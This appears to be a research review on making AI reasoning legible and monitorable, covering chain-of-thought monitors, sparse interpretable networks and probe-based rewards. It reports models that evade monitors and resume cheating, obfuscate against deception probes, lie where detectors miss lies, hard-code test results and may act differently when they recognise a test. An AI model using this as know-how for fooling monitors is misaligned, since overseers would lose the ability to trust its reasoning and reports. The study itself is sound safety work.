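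Replacement gives developers a better-behaved model, but they may never learn what the old one was hiding. Replacement also depends on the model having an honest approach that training can reach. The researchers suspect that their coding model could easily find one, and that openly described cheating was harder for it to find after being penalised. On a task that nobody can do honestly, a model trained this way would at best fail or give up.

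The distinction also makes some apparent gains in openness difficult to interpret. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to get a model to mention when it suspected a test. The share of chains of thought that mentioned being tested rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with a strong penalty on changing the model's outputs, but fell to 7.2% with a weak one. In both cases the model also complied with far fewer harmful requests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they had made it state suspicions it already had or changed its behaviour more broadly. Each result comes from a single training run.

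### Informative about what, and to whom?

A CoT can help predict an output without helping a monitor detect cheating. Suppose a program is equally likely to cheat or not and, independently, equally likely to use a loop or recursion. A CoT that reveals only that the program uses a loop carries log 2, or 0.69, nats of information about the program but none about whether it cheats.

Anwar and colleagues proved the general result. If a CoT and output share no information beyond what is in the prompt, reading the CoT can't help a monitor. If they do share some, it still may not help. More exactly, suppose the CoT carries *I* units of information about the property that the monitor is looking for. An ideal monitor that reads the CoT can then be more accurate than one that reads only the prompt by at most

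√(2 × I)

With *I* at 0.02, for example, the CoT could raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

A real monitor may do worse than the ideal one because it can't predict which output a CoT will lead to (the *information gap*), or because it can't judge the output even if it can predict it (the *elicitation error*). A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because it can predict what its own CoTs lead to, even when they are in a private code.

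A weakness of the reward is that it uses the model's own probabilities, so it directly measures whether the model, rather than a person, can read the CoT. People can read the resulting CoT only to the extent that the original model used words as people do and the constraint preserves that usage.

In practice, the reward has worked better than this worry suggests. Anwar and colleagues added it to training that also rewarded models for completing tasks and for being cleared by a monitor. In the coding task, models trained without the reward cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating once they had learned to evade the monitor. With the reward, cheating gradually disappeared. In the coding task and a mathematics task, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers rewarded correct verdicts directly, which requires knowing which verdicts are correct. In a third task,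 translating mathematics into a formal language, cheating fell substantially but didn't disappear.

Bakker and Anwar also tried the reward on a model with undamaged CoTs. Their stronger text monitor got better at predicting whether the model would respond safely to harmful requests, with balanced accuracy on HarmBench rising from 63.8% to 74.6%. A probe improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. The training used no safety labels, so this is the best evidence that the method can help with a property the developers didn't specify in advance.

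The simplest way for a model to game the reward is to write its output in the CoT. Such a CoT would be perfectly informative about the output but useless to anyone who can already see it. Anwar and colleagues report that this didn't happen. They suggest that this is because language models naturally use the CoT to reason step by step, and because the output isn't settled while the model is writing the CoT. The second reason is not very reassuring, because a model can work out its answer first and copy it at the end.

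A mild version of this seems to occur. In most of Bakker and Anwar's published examples from the customer-service test, the retrained model's CoT ends with the words "Final answer: yes", which makes the task easy for a monitor that can't see the answer. But these CoTs also mention the internal report that confirms the defect, which is what an overseer would want to know.

To check whether the reasoning still affected the answer, the researchers restarted the model from many points along a CoT and looked for stretches that changed how likely it was to give its final answer. After training, 41.9% of the compressed model's CoTs on GPQA contained at least one such stretch, up from 37.4%, but the margins of error overlap a lot. In a test with ethical dilemmas and a biasing hint, the share rose from 24% to 32%, but the CoTs also more than doubled in length. The researchers chose to stop that run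 at 50 steps after seeing that further training made the CoTs much longer still. The evidence that CoTs became more important to the answer is therefore weak.

### Simpler networks

Developers can also try to make a model's internals easier to understand without using an interpreter's judgments. An ordinary language model is *dense*, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero and each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set most of the weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

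For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. This circuit has only nine connections. It still did the task when the researchers froze the rest of the model, and the model's performance collapsed when they removed the circuit.

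The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake that they hadn't seen. One model tracked the depth of nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the prediction could have failed.

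Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Making a model sparser makes it easier to understand but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead to look in sparse models for patterns that also occur in dense ones, or to train a sparse model to imitate a dense one on an important subject such as deception.

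Counting zeros, like counting words for a length penalty, doesn't involve a conclusion that a model could exploit. But a small circuit isn't necessarily a clear one. On harder tasks, the remaining neurons still had several functions at once, and the researchers call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some further encouragement, since it found that people can separately explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

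### Probes and lie detectors in the reward

Rewarding a model based on a probe's readings sometimes works, though it seems risky. The main example is the probe-based training in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which reduced Gemma-3-12B-IT's false claims by 58%. The researchers used one set of probes to find claims that the model had probably made up. They then asked the model to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second set of probes scored its response.

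Only a small part of the 58% comes from a change in what the model writes unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text make it more careful later on | 35 |
| Corrections fix or retract false claims | 13 |

The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become more cautious.

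The probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues credit this to having the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text during training. The new model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. Writing a good correction was apparently easier than writing a bad one that fooled the probe, though the researchers say this could change with more training.

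A frozen reader isn't always enough, however. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe to detect answers that contradicted facts in the prompt. They used it to label examples for training, again with the original model's activations. A true answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, lying earns

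2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, so honesty should win if the detector catches more than a third of lies.

With one common method of reinforcement learning, the detector had to catch a far larger share of lies than that. Models lied in over 85% of their answers when it caught less than about 70% of lies. The calculation assumes the model tells ordinary lies, but training favours the lies the detector misses, as in the toy model of concealment.

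Cundy and Gleave identify several conditions that favour honesty:

- The detector catches more than 90% of lies. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in only 8% of its answers.
- The model learns from fixed pairs of answers and not from its own attempts, so it has less chance to discover what the detector misses. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.
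- A penalty keeps the model close to an honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying down towards zero.

They also recommend keeping another monitor out of training to check the result. The original detector could still be useful, because many of the successful lies scored higher than true answers and only just below the detection threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

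Frontier developers may find these conditions hard to meet. Their reasoning models learn from their own attempts, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers are using increasingly weak penalties for moving away from the starting model. Cundy and Gleave's experiments also began with models already trained to be honest, and rewarded undetected lies by design.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks by writing the expected test results into their programs. Training against a deception probe produced either honesty or one of two kinds of obfuscation, so the risk does not arise only from artificial rewards.

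### Can a model game any score for legibility?

Critics could reasonably object that every measure of legibility is another target that models can learn to game. If developers reward a model for high grades from a language-model judge, the easiest way to get them may be to choose an answer first and then write a neat story to justify it. These experiments don't refute this objection, but they show that some scores are much harder to earn by imitating legibility than others.

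Suppose a model picks answer B in 85% of attempts when the prompt contains a hint, and in 25% when it doesn't. Its CoT omits the hint and gives a plausible argument from physics. A judge grading the CoT for clarity might give it full marks. The developer could instead ask a reader of the CoT to predict the model's answer without the hint, then run the model that way and check. A reader who believes the physics argument will predict B and be right 25% of the time, while a reader given an honest CoT that mentioned the hint will predict an answer other than B and be right 75% of the time.

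If developers reward accurate predictions, the model can raise its score by mentioning the hint. It can also make its explanation true by relying on the physics and ignoring the hint. The second option still games the reward in a sense, but most developers would be happy with it.

Such a test covers only the changes that somebody thinks to make. A model that recognises tests could behave predictably in them and differently elsewhere, and an unhelpful but consistent model would also be easy to predict. Each prediction also requires more attempts from the model and more work from the reader. The reader can't be a network trained alongside the model, because the two could develop a private code, as happened with the networks that Dingeto trained to describe activations.
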